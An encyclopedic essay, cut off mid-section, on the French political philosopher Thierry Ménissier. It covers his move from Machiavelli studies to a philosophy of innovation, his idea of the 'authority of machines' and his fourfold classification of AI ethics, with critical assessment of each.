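# Thierry Ménissier on innovation, AI ethics and politics

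## From Machiavelli to a philosophy of innovation (to 2022)

Thierry Ménissier (born 1964) is a French political philosopher and a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes. He began as a scholar of Niccolò Machiavelli, the early sixteenth-century Florentine official and writer. Around 2010 he turned to the philosophy of innovation, and then to the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence. From September 2019 to December 2024 he directed the Ethics and AI chair at MIAI, Grenoble's multidisciplinary institute for AI. Two ideas from those years recur in his work. One is the "authority of machines", his name for the standing that AI systems acquire when users trust them enough to let them author decisions. The other is a division of AI ethics into four kinds. He writes mostly in French, and much of his work consists of articles and talks. His author page on the French journal portal Cairn.info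 lists 46 articles, on subjects from Dante's idea of empire to world rugby.

### The Machiavelli scholar

In a note to *Philosophie et innovation, ou philosophie de l'innovation ?*, Ménissier (2011) writes that he passed the agrégation (the competitive examination for philosophy teachers), took a doctorate in political studies at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales in Paris, and holds a habilitation (the French licence to supervise research) in political science. He describes himself as a specialist in the history of political ideas who now studies how new technologies affect democratic society.

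Ménissier first worked on Machiavelli. He opened a conference talk, *La rupture machiavélienne dans la découverte du jeu social des passions* (1998), by calling Machiavelli a victim of his own reputation. In 2010 he published *Machiavel ou la politique du centaure*, whose title recalls the half-man, half-beast tutor of princes in chapter 18 of *The Prince*. He also translated *The Prince* and wrote a commentary on it.

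What he takes from Machiavelli he puts most personally in the opening of a later book. Ménissier (2017), in *Introduction de MACHIAVEL. OMBRES ET LUMIERES DU POLITIQUE*, recalls reading *The Prince* at twenty and feeling a paradox that has stayed with him: nobody sheds more light on how people deal with one another, and nobody makes those dealings look darker. He credits Machiavelli with pulling him back, whenever he looked up at the sky of Ideas, to the messy reality of collective action. (The line about darkness he borrows from the philosopher Pierre Manent. Ménissier (2014), in *L’antimachiavélisme de Pierre Manent*, argues that this opponent of Machiavelli also draws inspiration from him.)

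Ménissier also finds a method in Machiavelli. As secretary of Florence's Second Chancery from 1498, Machiavelli wrote thousands of pages of reports for superiors who had to decide from a distance. He described the facts, guessed at the players' motives and worked out what each possible decision would lead to. Ménissier sums up this job as simplifying a complex reality without impoverishing it. He also admires Machiavelli for destroying the temptation to "enchant" human relations while still defending a demanding ethics of virtue. In the seminar talk *Création et innovation, l'expérience philosophique*, Ménissier (2010) reduced Machiavelli's founding intuition to the thesis that illusion is a permanent part of political reality and that no politics gets beyond it.

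By 2012 Ménissier was professor of philosophy at the Grenoble Institut de l'Innovation. He later held his chair of political philosophy jointly at the university's institute of philosophy and its management school, Grenoble IAE.

### A programme for philosophers

In the 2011 article, Ménissier sets out a plan of work and complains that philosophers, apart from a few such as Bernard Stiegler, have neglected innovation, although economists, management scholars, sociologists and historians have all studied it. He suspects that academic philosophers are not fond of technology and are reluctant to think with concepts from business management.

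Ménissier starts his definition of innovation from ordinary usage, in which an invention often turns up by surprise, while an innovation responds to something people feel they lack and is recognised by the uses it generates. The steam engine and the home computer count as innovations because they reorganised industry and then society. But he finds "need" too vague to define innovation. The steam engine ended up doing far more than the most imaginative industrialist of its day could have asked for. He therefore proposes that a real innovation, such as the Internet, reorganises people's needs by opening them to possibilities that nobody could fully foresee. Innovation also doesn't require a market. Progressive taxation, the right to work and social security were nineteenth-century social innovations that came out of political demands.

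From there he sets philosophers four tasks and gives the most space to the one about history. He suggests that innovation may be replacing progress as the concept through which modern people understand change. Belief in progress assumed that time runs in a fairly straight line, that people master their techniques, that knowledge accumulates and that life improves as a result. In 1914 the most developed nations turned their science on one another, and the belief never recovered. Borrowing a remark from the physicist Étienne Klein, he adds that people still cling to it negatively, by dreading that progress might stop. Innovation offers societies in this position a way to renew their relation to the future.

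For Kant, Comte or Condorcet, technical advance counted as progress only if it served the moral end of improving human beings. That requirement is lost when innovation replaces progress, because innovation, as managers and economists use the term, has no such purpose. Ménissier draws two further contrasts. Progress meant a general direction for humanity, whereas innovations are separate, targeted changes, often made with a market in view. The discoverer who contributed to progress also kept some control over the work, while the innovator loses control because the novelty arises unexpectedly and spreads among many universities, firms and investors with different interests. This last point fits poorly with his opening definition, which treated surprise as the mark of invention and innovation as the more deliberate of the two. His own correction about needs partly resolves the tension, because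 people can set out to fill a lack and still be surprised by what fills it.

The task Ménissier sets for anthropology concerns making and acting. Aristotle distinguished *poiesis*, which produces an object outside itself, from *praxis*, which is its own end, as in dancing. He ranked the product above the activity where the two are separate, but Ménissier thinks the classical treatment as a whole values production less than action. Hannah Arendt revived this hierarchy in the twentieth century, placing action above labour and work. Ménissier replies that her target was the technology of the industrial societies that produced totalitarianism, and that innovation societies may not fit the pattern. He draws on her own idea of "natality", the human capacity to begin something new. This is an attractive suggestion more than an argument. To make it, he describes Arendt's "work" as toil tied to profitability,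 when her term covers the making of durable things of every kind, which surely includes a good deal of innovation.

On ethics, Ménissier turns to utopia. Unlike Plato, Saint-Simon and Marx meant to build their ideal societies, and Ménissier thinks their project has half succeeded, since people now expect science to ease their lives and technology to push back the limits of body and mind. He argues that utopia has become invisible because everyone lives inside it. Ménissier (2012), *Les « sociétés innovantes », des utopies réalisées ?*, puts the same thought as a question. In 2011 he had argued that two parts of any utopia worth the name were still missing: equal access to the conditions of well-being (at least care and a decent education) and a balance with the natural environment. He considers both necessary for any complete innovation. He adds that philosophers should keep asking what "better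 for humans" means for each new technology, in a sort of permanent assembly on utopia.

For Ménissier, the political task is to renovate French republicanism, and two matters seem urgent to him. The first is citizens' use of mobile phones, blogs and social networks, where he sees a "fifth power" emerging that belongs neither to the state nor to the economically dominant. The second is territory. France had been building regional competitiveness clusters that tie universities to industry, which raises the question, for a republic that promises equality, of what happens to the regions without one. The hope placed in the fifth power has held up least well, and by April 2024 Ménissier was giving a talk in Nice on "the algorithmic capture of democracy".

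### *Innovations*, a philosophical inquiry

Ménissier (2021), in *Innovations*, made a book out of the question about progress. (The publisher, Hermann, put 2021 on the copyright page. Some references give 2020, among them the title of the review by Nacima Baron (2022), in *Thierry Ménissier, 2020, Innovations*.)

The book opens by charging that public institutions, following the market, promote a soothing picture of innovation that has quietly obscured the older terms "progress" and "revolution". Baron explains that Saint-Simon and Comte meant more by progress than better machines. Progressivism was political, ranging from reform to the overthrow of the established order, and it included the view that social classes have opposed interests. The ideology of innovation still promises improvement but leaves out this conflict.

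Ménissier traces the economic idea of innovation to Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist whose *Theory of Economic Development* appeared in 1911. In Schumpeter's account, an entrepreneur introduces an innovation, which unbalances the whole system of production until it readjusts around the new thing. He later named this process creative destruction, and it explains much about the booms and slumps of modern industry. Ménissier accepts this as economics but objects to treating the engine of capitalism as a guide for society. He thinks people deceive themselves when they hope that innovation will end conflict, keep the social order in equilibrium or steer the common history of humanity. His distrust of promises of change without conflict seems to reflect his study of Machiavelli, who traced the liberty of Rome to the quarrels between its nobles and its people. Ménissier gave such "tumults"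 a chapter of his 2017 book.

The term "innovation" came from industrial economics and has spread to every sector. According to Baron, Ménissier distinguishes three promises in the term: efficiency in the use of techniques, renewal of the social practices that give those techniques meaning, and a higher market value for goods and services. A hospital or a town council with nothing to sell can still offer the first two, which is why innovation methods have spread, along with *tiers-lieux* (third places), the shared workshops and labs where people gather to produce change.

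The central claim is that innovation differs from progress and often contradicts what progress promised. Baron gives the example of self-service payment terminals in supermarkets, which are new but do nothing for the ecological or social record of large retailers, and probably nothing for customer satisfaction. Roger-Pol Droit, in *Ne confondons plus innovations et progrès !*, highlights a stronger version of the thesis. Ménissier treats innovation as a paradigm with its own logic and sees something "anti-progressive" in it, because people make rupture an absolute imperative only once they have stopped believing in Progress.

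The weaker thesis is hard to deny. The stronger one is a claim about historical causes, and Schumpeter gives a reason to doubt it. Firms that must innovate to survive will produce many new products whether or not anybody believes in progress. The loss of faith in progress may explain why governments and universities adopted the vocabulary of innovation, but it explains the continuing flow of new products less well.

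In the middle of the book, Ménissier describes two opposing trends. Algorithms run more and more of social life, to the point where societies lose their means of action and their imagination. Meanwhile, small communities of innovators multiply and regain some autonomy, often on the open model, in which people contribute without pay. He therefore advises anyone promoting an innovation not to always try to overcome resistance, advice that Baron connects with Ménissier's reading of Machiavelli. People who resist a new device reveal complications that its promoters had missed. He also wants industry to stop dividing society into emitters of innovation, such as start-ups, and receivers, such as towns in search of solutions. Putting a product on the market is a separate operation from putting it into use, and firms plan the first far more carefully.

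In the last part, his chief worry is AI. He argues that it impoverishes people's material practices and imagination, and so weakens their capacity to innovate. He also thinks it encourages restless, narcissistic consumption and ties users into service contracts until they own nothing tangible. The claim that AI weakens innovation is a large empirical one, but as Baron relays it, it rests on a philosophical account of desire and ownership, with no measurement of what AI users go on to invent. Ménissier still thinks innovation can do good if people understand it as the ability to face and bear uncertainty. He also sketches an ethics for judging which novelties benefit society, and under what conditions.

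Both reviewers recommend the book, though Baron seems to have found it easier to read than Droit did. She calls it short, easy and clear, and thinks young researchers could use it to connect disciplines that rarely meet. Droit admires its breadth (the bibliography runs to 25 pages) and its refusal of false inevitabilities, but warns that it makes no effort to charm the reader and takes some tenacity. Only Baron raises a substantive objection, writing that Ménissier does not entirely avoid a binary choice between the "high-yield" innovation of industry and management and an open, creative society of innovation. The criticism seems fair, since Ménissier's own 2011 article described innovating groups as mixtures in which academic research, business and a favourable local economy depend on one another. If that is right, the same people often belong to both the open community and the profitable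 firm.

By 2022 he had an answer of sorts in social innovation. The idea draws on Cornelius Castoriadis, the Greek-French philosopher who argued that every society institutes itself through shared meanings it creates, which he called its imaginary. Schumpeter tied innovation to industry and the consumer economy. Industry has since changed, consumer societies suffer from a crisis of desire, and their collective imagination has weakened. In these conditions, Ménissier argues, innovation has become a way of understanding collective action in general, and a society can use social innovation to remake the meanings it lives by. Social security, his example from 2011, fits the idea well. Without any new machine, it changed what citizens believed they owed one another when someone fell ill or grew old, and institutions then formed around that belief. An ethics of innovation would therefore have to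 judge what kind of common life an innovation helps to institute, at a time when societies face ecological and other transitions.

### Why technology is never neutral

Ménissier's later work on AI relies throughout on the claim that technology is never neutral, which follows from his earlier account of innovation. If an important technology reorganises needs, it helps shape the purposes people use it for, so it cannot be a tool without values whose effects depend entirely on its users. Studying the machine alone is also not enough to understand its meaning, because an invention, Ménissier wrote in 2011, takes on its full sense only through the reorganisation of production and exchange that it sets off.

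For Ménissier, the right object of study is therefore the sociotechnical device (*dispositif sociotechnique*), meaning the technology together with the practices, interests and institutions that give it its meaning. Facial recognition was an early case. In December 2019 he shared a seminar with Claude Castelluccia of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, on whether it is ethically good or bad. In his title, Ménissier called facial recognition devices a "sociotechnical reality" and an issue for public and private liberties. Studying them this way means asking who keeps the images, who acts on a match, and whether a passer-by can refuse, as well as how often the matching software makes errors.

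A technology can be non-neutral without determining its effects; otherwise, Ménissier's interest in resistance would make no sense. A critic might reply that the claim is then close to a truism, since everything people build reflects some interest. The claim is indeed not very informative on its own. Making it informative requires showing which effects a given device makes more likely and by how much, which takes knowledge of the device that philosophers seldom have.

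### The Ethics and AI chair

The AI ethics chair at MIAI, which opened in 2019 as one of the first four institutes of its kind in France, gave Ménissier colleagues who could help. *Bilan scientifique chaire éthique-IA MIAI UGA 2019-2024* (Ménissier, 2025) describes a group of about fifteen researchers from the humanities and social sciences, including philosophers, communication scholars and lawyers. Their task was to connect these disciplines with computer science and robotics and to develop ethical rules compatible with democratic values.

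Ménissier states three working postulates. The first is that the social sciences and humanities need scientific and technical knowledge of AI, and that no philosopher can judge it from above. Here he refers to the "empirical turn" in the philosophy of technology, the shift from pronouncements on technology in general to the study of particular technologies. The second is that philosophers can think about AI only by working with other disciplines. The third is that researchers of different generations find new subjects and angles by working together.

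Some of the group's work shows what the first postulate meant in practice. Louis Devillaine studied how data scientists in industry build a dataset, the stage at which someone decides what the system will learn as the truth. The seminars covered the concepts of computer ethics, power, health and law, and in 2020 Ménissier published an article on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI that borrowed the phrase "Machiavellian moment" from the history of republican thought. The report lists 48 events and 75 contributions to conferences and seminars. These figures come from the chair's own director and measure activity more than results, but they slightly support the third postulate, since Ménissier's name is on eight of the 22 contributions to international conferences.

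He directed the chair until it ended in December 2024. He and five colleagues had scheduled a public course on society and AI for the following spring, with six two-hour sessions at Grenoble's municipal library.

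## The authority of machines and political freedom (2020 to 2024)

### A Machiavellian moment in Montreal

In his 2020 *Raisons politiques* article on the Montreal Declaration, Ménissier asked whether artificial intelligence had reached a "Machiavellian moment". J. G. A. Pocock, a historian of political thought, used the phrase for the point at which a republic's citizens realize that it may not last and that they must act to preserve it. His main example was Florence in Machiavelli's day, whose citizens had recovered their republic in 1494 and had good reason to fear losing it again.

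The Université de Montréal launched work on the Montréal Declaration in November 2017 and presented the results a year later. The organisers held dozens of events, including citizens' cafés and "co-construction" days, according to the university's *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018). Participants discussed scenarios on themes such as the smart city and the world of work. They first described the ethical problems they expected in 2025, then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020. The finished Declaration has ten principles and three stated aims: an ethical framework for AI, a digital transition that benefits everyone, and a national and international forum for discussion.

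Taken in Pocock's sense, the phrase makes the large claim that drafting the Declaration was a political act, in which a community saw a danger coming and deliberated while there was still time. The exercise fits this description well, since participants looked ahead to 2025 to decide what to do immediately. It is harder to see the participants as a republic, because a university convened them, they could not pass laws, and nobody has to sign the Declaration. The question mark in Ménissier's title is therefore justified, though his later list of publications omits it.

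Critics of such frameworks go further. They argue that academic experts, often philosophers versed in John Rawls or trolley problems, arrive after the technology does and make it seem socially acceptable without examining the economic changes behind it. Some evidence from Montreal fits this objection. Senneville Robert conducted twelve interviews in the AI communities of Montreal and Toronto, and found that the Montreal representatives identified more strongly with a programme of "ethical and responsible" development. Developers may accept this ethics willingly because it requires them to change little. But the French text, the Université de Montréal's *La Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable*, is meant for more than companies and researchers, including people who want to contest bad or careless directions in AI or to alert the public.

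The objection should carry weight with a reader of Machiavelli. In the Roman quarrels that Machiavelli admired, the people had tribunes who could obstruct the nobles, and he put little faith in shared principles. The Declaration gave citizens a part in the drafting but no comparable power to obstruct. Ménissier is also closer to the Declaration than an outside judge would be. In 2023 he edited a journal issue with Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who helped write the Declaration. Berns, Dilhac and colleagues introduced the issue in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs*. Ménissier and Dilhac also supervised Bretel (2024), a study of the people who signed the Declaration.

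### From reliability to authority

One of the Declaration's ten principles is that AI must not lessen human responsibility for decisions. In *Confiance en l'intelligence artificielle et autorité des machines*, Ménissier (2021) explains how AI could lessen that responsibility without anyone intending it.

Ménissier begins by asking whether people who book a train through an app or ask a chatbot for help trust the machine or only believe it is reliable. The sociologist Louis Quéré suspected that people misuse the word when they speak of trusting an object, because the model case of trust is a relation between two persons. Ménissier accepts the distinction and complains that the European talk of "trustworthy AI" blurs it. Reliability allows a technology to spread, but he is interested in the point at which people feel assured enough to give up control and hand over roles that weigh on them.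 Blockchain, the shared digital ledger that *The Economist* called a "trust machine" in 2015, is supposed to relieve people of the work of bankers, notaries and even politicians.

Ménissier thinks designers have made this more likely. Every major technological change, such as the move from steam to electricity, required people to rely on something new. But a steam engine was inert in a way that today's devices are not. Their makers start from the "user experience" and build interfaces that appeal to the senses and the emotions, so that a program comes across as a friend, an auxiliary or an assistant. Ménissier adopts the sociologists' term "non-human agents" for such devices and writes of a "capture of trust" (*captation de confiance*). People come to treat the device as a partner in a social relation, although only its reliability has been established.

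He then asks whether this amounts to authority, and rejects two familiar meanings of the word because a machine fits neither. In the philosophical sense, a being has authority if it governs itself, as Descartes's thinking subject masters its own thoughts. In the ethical sense, a person gains authority over others by showing virtue under trial. Ménissier takes a third meaning from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people create a state by authorising it to act for them. The state is an artificial "person", and it has authority because its subjects recognise it as a credible source of decisions that will count as theirs, even if it is not wise or good.

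According to Ménissier, users now do something similar without saying so. Because they trust the system's expertise, they "authorise" it to become the impersonal author of what they do. His examples include aircraft autopilots and "decentralised courts", in which parties accept a blockchain system's verdicts as valid. He also imagines a smart city that residents come to regard as the author of its own decisions about water, energy and transport.

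This upsets another Hobbesian doctrine, that authority, not truth, makes the law. Ménissier thinks governments increasingly reverse this doctrine, because a decision's legitimacy now comes from the quality of the expertise behind it. The trend goes back to the rise of state statistics, but algorithms push it much further.

He finds the same logic in the way companies and public bodies talk about AI. The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger held that science uses fictions, which are assumptions that people know to be false but adopt because they are useful. Ménissier sees an unstated doctrine of this kind in the promotion of AI. Nobody in industry or the European Commission believes that an algorithm is a Hobbesian person, but they present it as one because it calculates expertly and is constant and reassuring. The parallel fits the promoters better than the users, who may forget that this is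 a fiction when they consult a friendly assistant.

Ménissier insists that he does not want to give machines political power. He calls their authority political because he uses a political argument to reveal it. This is a weak reason, since using Hobbes to analyse a chess club does not make the club political. His examples offer a better reason, which is that the systems decide matters for many people at once.

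### Does relying on a machine authorise it?

The argument depends on the step from expertise to authorisation, and Hobbes himself makes trouble for it. In *Leviathan* the subjects are the authors, and the sovereign is the actor who performs in their name. Ménissier turns this around when he makes the machine the author of the user's acts. The difference matters, because Hobbes's subjects own whatever the sovereign does. If users had authorised their machines in this strict sense, they would be fully answerable for the results, and it would be hard to see why responsibility should be in crisis. (Hobbes also denied that inanimate things could be authors. An overseer may act for a bridge, but the bridge cannot authorise the overseer.)

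Another, simpler worry is that a person can rely completely on a tool without submitting to it, as a sailor does with a compass. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished advice, which gives a person one more reason to weigh, from an authoritative directive, which replaces the weighing. By that measure, a doctor who compares a program's diagnosis with her own examination is using expertise, but Ménissier's word "authority" begins to fit if she has stopped examining the patient because the program is usually right.

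Consent is another difficulty. Ménissier cites research in which people expected good things from automated decisions but were hardly aware of them, and tended not to accept them once they were. It is odd to say that people have authorised something they have barely noticed. He calls the authorisation "implicit", which fits a crew used to relying on an autopilot better than a person whose data a company collects unseen. The decentralised court is his strongest case because the parties know about the system and agree to be bound. But the output has force there because of a rule that people made and could repeal.

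Ménissier's claim about responsibility still stands. For him, being responsible means being able to recognise an act as one's own, trace it to a considered decision and accept its consequences. Algorithms find correlations faster than people do, and he worries that this help can hinder the choices it was meant to support. He hypothesises a crisis of responsibility with psychological, ethical, legal and political effects. People can keep signing decisions they no longer make, and this is a problem whether or not it counts as authorisation in Hobbes's sense.

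The idea has reached some readers outside Grenoble. In the Belgian essay *Autorité des machines*, Constantinidis (2025) takes it up, writing that digital tools seem to be starting to exercise authority over people's lives, or rather, in a useful correction, that people are conferring it on them.

### Milgram's experiment with a machine

Ménissier proposed to test when people stop weighing advice. He modelled the test on the experiments of Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist who in the early 1960s told volunteers to give another person electric shocks. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and in the best-known version 26 of 40 went to the highest level. Milgram explained this by the "agentic state", in which a person feels like the instrument of another's will and no longer feels responsible. Ménissier asks whether expert machines can put people in the same state.

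He sketches two series of experiments in which a subject receives conflicting advice from a human being and an expert AI. In one series, ordinary people would face either a matter of calculation, such as a financial investment, or an emotionally charged decision, such as choosing a medical treatment for themselves or somebody they love. In the other, people who hold authority, such as judges, scholars and public officials, would make a routine decision, like a court ruling or a local decree, and then a similar one during a political crisis or a health emergency.

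The experimenters could also reveal or hide which advice came from the machine. Ménissier likes the blind version because it would reduce any bias in favour of humans. He admits that it would make conflicts of loyalty harder to observe, but still thinks it could show that people treat AI as a Hobbesian person. That seems wrong, because someone who picks the better of two unlabelled recommendations has shown good judgement without deferring to anyone.

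Ménissier's most vivid example is a fire in a smart building. The building's AI system, which the occupant knows to be reliable, tells her to leave by the window while a firefighter talks to her through the door. She has to decide which of them to obey.

It is a good question, but it differs from Milgram's. Milgram's volunteers had to choose between an order and their conscience while a victim cried out in the next room. The woman in the burning building wants to live and has to choose between two advisers, both meant to help her survive. A study of obedience would need the machine to tell her to do something she thought was morally wrong.

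Ménissier seems never to have run the experiment. His final report on the chair lists no such experiment among its talks, publications and doctoral theses. He did continue to speak about trust and the authority of machines, including to health researchers in Ottawa in December 2022.

Paul Robinette and colleagues had already tested something close to the fire scene in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Participants followed a guide robot to a room, and the researchers then set off smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions in the emergency, although it had just guided half of them badly. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. Belief in the robot's reliability can hardly explain why people who had just seen it fail still followed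 it, which supports Ménissier's view that users grant machines more authority than their record warrants. But the experiment included no firefighter, so it could not show that people prefer a machine to a human expert. Some participants may also have trusted the university to keep them safe, a doubt also raised about Milgram's work.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports experiments that bear on the responsibility side of the argument. The researchers paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned money. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine and set only a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five stayed honest. The participants were directing the machine, not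 obeying it, and Hobbes would have attributed every false report to them. But the vagueness of the instruction let them profit from a lie without quite telling it. Responsibility can evidently weaken without any authority above the person, a possibility that Ménissier's comparison with Milgram leaves out.

### Voluntary servitude

Milgram's experiment concerns individuals, so to explain how a whole society might give up its freedom, Ménissier turned to Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century French magistrate and friend of Montaigne. La Boétie was puzzled that millions obey one man who has no power except what they give him. He argued that domination lasts because people consent to it, out of habit, for the sake of amusements, or because they profit from a lower position in the hierarchy. He called this voluntary servitude, and he thought people could free themselves simply by refusing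 to serve.

Ménissier raised the relevance of this thesis at a conference in Brussels in September 2020 and later wrote an article about it in Italian. *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique* (Ménissier, 2021) applies the thesis to the "algorithmic society", by which he means both exchanges on digital networks and social life assisted by computation. He calls a free existence the greatest challenge modern people have set themselves, and looks for the devices that may weaken it. This leads him to ask what living freely could consist of in such a society.

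The comparison with La Boétie fits in one respect, since nobody is forced to ask an assistant what to cook or which road to take, and each small convenience makes the next one easier to accept. It also completes the account of authority, because users could presumably withdraw the authority they have conferred.

It is less convincing about withdrawal. A person who gives up a social network may lose touch with friends, and one who refuses an employer's software may lose the job. Much of the data feeding these systems also comes from people who do not know they are supplying it, as Ménissier acknowledges in his article on trust. "Voluntary" is a better description of someone who enjoys a service than of someone who has no other way to apply for a benefit. The second person needs a collective remedy, through law or organised refusal, and La Boétie's advice to stop serving is of little use to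 somebody acting alone.

### The augmented institution

The problem becomes more acute when the state uses AI. In a 2022 article in the journal *Quaderni*, subtitled "for a public ethics of AI", Ménissier asked how far AI can "augment" an institution. In his foreword to the same issue, *L'IA, un artefact technologique porteur de promesses d'amélioration*, he answers that sociotechnical devices have served the sovereign functions of the state since ancient times, so technology in a court or a ministry is not scandalous. The new danger, he argues, is the authority of machines. Public services may mistake reliable algorithmic expertise for something that deserves trust, and adopt it on a large scale without asking what kind of society they want to promote.

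He connects this to "algorithmic governmentality", Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns's term for governing through data and correlation, and to "algocracy", John Danaher's term for rule by algorithm. Ménissier fears that such tendencies could lead to the automatic control of behaviour and put order and security ahead of civil liberties and privacy. His own contribution is to ask how this power becomes legitimate. A system needs no authority to steer people without their noticing, but when a court justifies its ruling by a program's accuracy, it gives the program some of the court's authority.

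Justice is the clearest example, and Ménissier also wrote about it for a law journal in January 2022. Suppose a judge receives a calculated risk of reoffending before sentencing. The figure is a new tool for the court if she can question it, depart from it and explain why. But if she could be blamed for departing from it and never for following it, the figure governs her decision in practice, even if she is independent by law. It follows from Ménissier's argument that somebody must be able to refuse the machine's advice and must answer for the decision either way.

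A defender of augmentation could reply that human judges are inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, and that officials hid behind rules long before they had computers. This is a serious objection, because a defendant may reasonably prefer a fairer sentence to a more human one, and Ménissier's account of authority provides no way to compare the two. His account does explain why accuracy alone is not enough, since a defendant has nobody to hold responsible if the judge has stopped judging, even when the program is perfectly accurate.

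### Sovereignty, capture and republican freedom

A state's sovereignty is also in doubt if it relies on systems it does not control. *Les formes imparfaites de la souveraineté numérique* (Ménissier, 2020), a seminar talk that became a book chapter in 2022, tests the classical notion of sovereignty against digital technology. Its full title distinguishes institutional, national and post-national, and popular forms, and calls them all imperfect. The distinctions are useful because politicians who promise "digital sovereignty" often conflate these forms. A ministry may run its own software on foreign chips. France or the European Union may build a complete digital industry, from data centres to applications, without giving citizens any say in what it does with their data. Popular sovereignty matters most for the argument about authority, because people can authorise a machine without noticing,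 and that is as much a problem with a French machine as with a foreign one.

In his Nice talk of April 2024, Ménissier called the danger "algorithmic capture". The word recalls the "capture of trust" of 2021, and in politics it already describes agencies that end up serving the industries they regulate. Capture in this sense leaves elections and parliaments in place. The term fits much of what worries Ménissier better than "servitude" does, because it does not require anyone's consent. It also needs firmer evidence, because one has to show whose interests the captured institution now serves.

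Ménissier's conception of freedom is fairly constant across these texts. For him, a free person must be the author of his or her own acts, and that person's assent to an institution must be really voluntary. In the article on trust, he describes legitimate authority as an expression of freedom, because people show their freedom in choosing what to obey. A machine therefore threatens freedom, even when it gives good advice, if people no longer know that they are choosing.

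This comes close to the philosopher Philip Pettit's republicanism, in which being free means living under nobody's arbitrary power, even if it is used kindly. Ménissier had called for a renewal of French republicanism in 2011, and in September 2023 he gave a talk in Lille on a distinctly republican question, whether a discourse of civic virtue is still possible in the algorithmic society. Yet he does not call the freedom in his 2021 texts republican. The article on trust draws on the philosophy of action and responsibility. "Vivre libre" starts near existentialism, and its French summary describes freedom as understood "from the philosophical point of view", while the English one, *Living free, what a project in the algorithmic society*, has "political" in place of "philosophical".

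If freedom mainly means being the author of one's decisions, the remedy is largely personal, and people should learn to notice when they have stopped deciding. Republican freedom also requires offices that can inspect a system, courts that can suspend it, and a way for those subject to it to object. Machiavelli's tribunes are a remedy of this institutional kind, and Ménissier's account of the authority of machines has no equivalent.

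## Four kinds of AI ethics and their use in design (2019 to 2024)

Ménissier comes closest to an institutional remedy in his work on ethics, which led him to recommend ethics committees and public debates. In *Quelle éthique pour l’IA ?*, a talk to a learned society in Grenoble, Ménissier (2019) asked what the "of" means in "ethics of AI". The phrase could mean ordinary ethics applied to a new technology, as when people in the nineteenth century adjusted their habits to electricity, or a professional ethics that belongs to computer scientists, as bioethics belongs to doctors. He liked the comparison with bioethics because it implies that the discussion requires some technical knowledge and makes computer scientists answerable to users for what they build.

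Ménissier saw a need for ethics because automation upsets the old division between what people freely decide and what they must answer for. Genetic prediction could make parents responsible for a disease they failed to treat before their child was born. A home full of sensors could run almost the whole life of a dependent adult. But he said nobody could yet be certain which form of ethics suited such cases, and he warned against closing the debate too quickly.

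*« Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle » comme signifiant flottant* examines eight daily newspapers in France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany in mid-2023. It treats "AI ethics" as a floating signifier, a vague term that rival groups compete to define.

### Four fields with shifting names

Ménissier (2021) argued in *Quelle éthique pour l’Intelligence Artificielle dans les procédures de gestion des ressources*, a talk on recruitment given in Lyon, that people should speak of AI ethics in the plural because four kinds were already in use. People working on different kinds hardly talked to one another, especially in France, where engineers lose contact with the humanities in their first years of study and humanities scholars lack technical knowledge.

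Computer ethics is the work of computer scientists who want their programs to meet criteria that are both technical and moral. *Ethique et Intelligence artificielle* (Ménissier, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists explicability, interpretability, accountability and transparency, which concern knowledge, and trust, responsibility and fairness, which concern society. Next to the list, Ménissier asks how to activate these values and remarks on the very large number of charters and declarations. These criteria are also limited because a program can be transparent, accountable and fair while serving a purpose that nobody ought to pursue.

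Artificial ethics is the work of roboticists and concerns machines in direct contact with people, such as self-driving cars and household robots. Ménissier said in 2021 that, strictly speaking, a machine would be ethical only if it could consciously choose between values, which no machine could do and perhaps none ever would. Given machines' limited autonomy at the time, the aim could only be to build ones that do no moral harm. In 2026 AI agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can do this without consciously choosing between values, so the aim of doing no moral harm is now much harder to meet, even if his definition still stands.

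Digital and data ethics deals with networks, platforms and the data that people create and manage on them. It involves nearly everyone concerned, from designers and companies to users, public authorities and the social scientists who study them. Ménissier gives it no list of values, though privacy and consent are obvious candidates. The field's weakness is that it is hard to say what it leaves out, since most AI products run on data and reach people through a platform.

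The ethics of AI uses is about the ends a sociotechnical device serves. Ménissier assigns it mainly to philosophers, who can give new meaning to old concepts such as authority, responsibility and autonomy. But he thinks they need sociologists, anthropologists and social psychologists, and that it works fully only where citizens debate the options in public. It therefore depends on others to organise those debates. In English he calls it "UX AI ethics", after "user experience", although he had blamed user-experience design for capturing people's trust.

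Ménissier's terminology has changed over time. In 2019 he described the ethics of AI as one sector of computer ethics, but by 2021 he treated computer ethics as one of the four ethics of AI. "Algorithmic ethics" was then another name for computer ethics, but in the 2024 slides it appears beside artificial and robotic ethics. The abstract of *Les quatre éthiques de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), the article that gave the classification its name, mentions four forms of discourse but lists five, with algorithmic ethics as a separate item.

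A chatbot falls under all four headings, because computer scientists write it, train it on data from platforms and release it to talk to people more or less unsupervised. The scheme therefore works better as a description of four ways of talking about AI, each with its own specialists, than as a way of sorting machines or problems. The word "discourse" suggests the first reading.

### Moral Machine and Tay

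Ménissier's main example of artificial ethics going wrong is Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It adapts the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Visitors to the site decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid killing somebody. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

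In 2019 Ménissier objected that this game had come to seem like the required way to think about self-driving cars. He argued that it makes the choice look simple only by making every option kill someone, and that it does not help people trying to get out of that situation. He called it a vector of despair and wondered whether it was a "tragic sophism". In his 2024 slides he adds that many ethicists see no ethical significance in the dilemma, and that its designers showed no understanding of cultural contexts because computer scientists do not yet talk to anthropologists.

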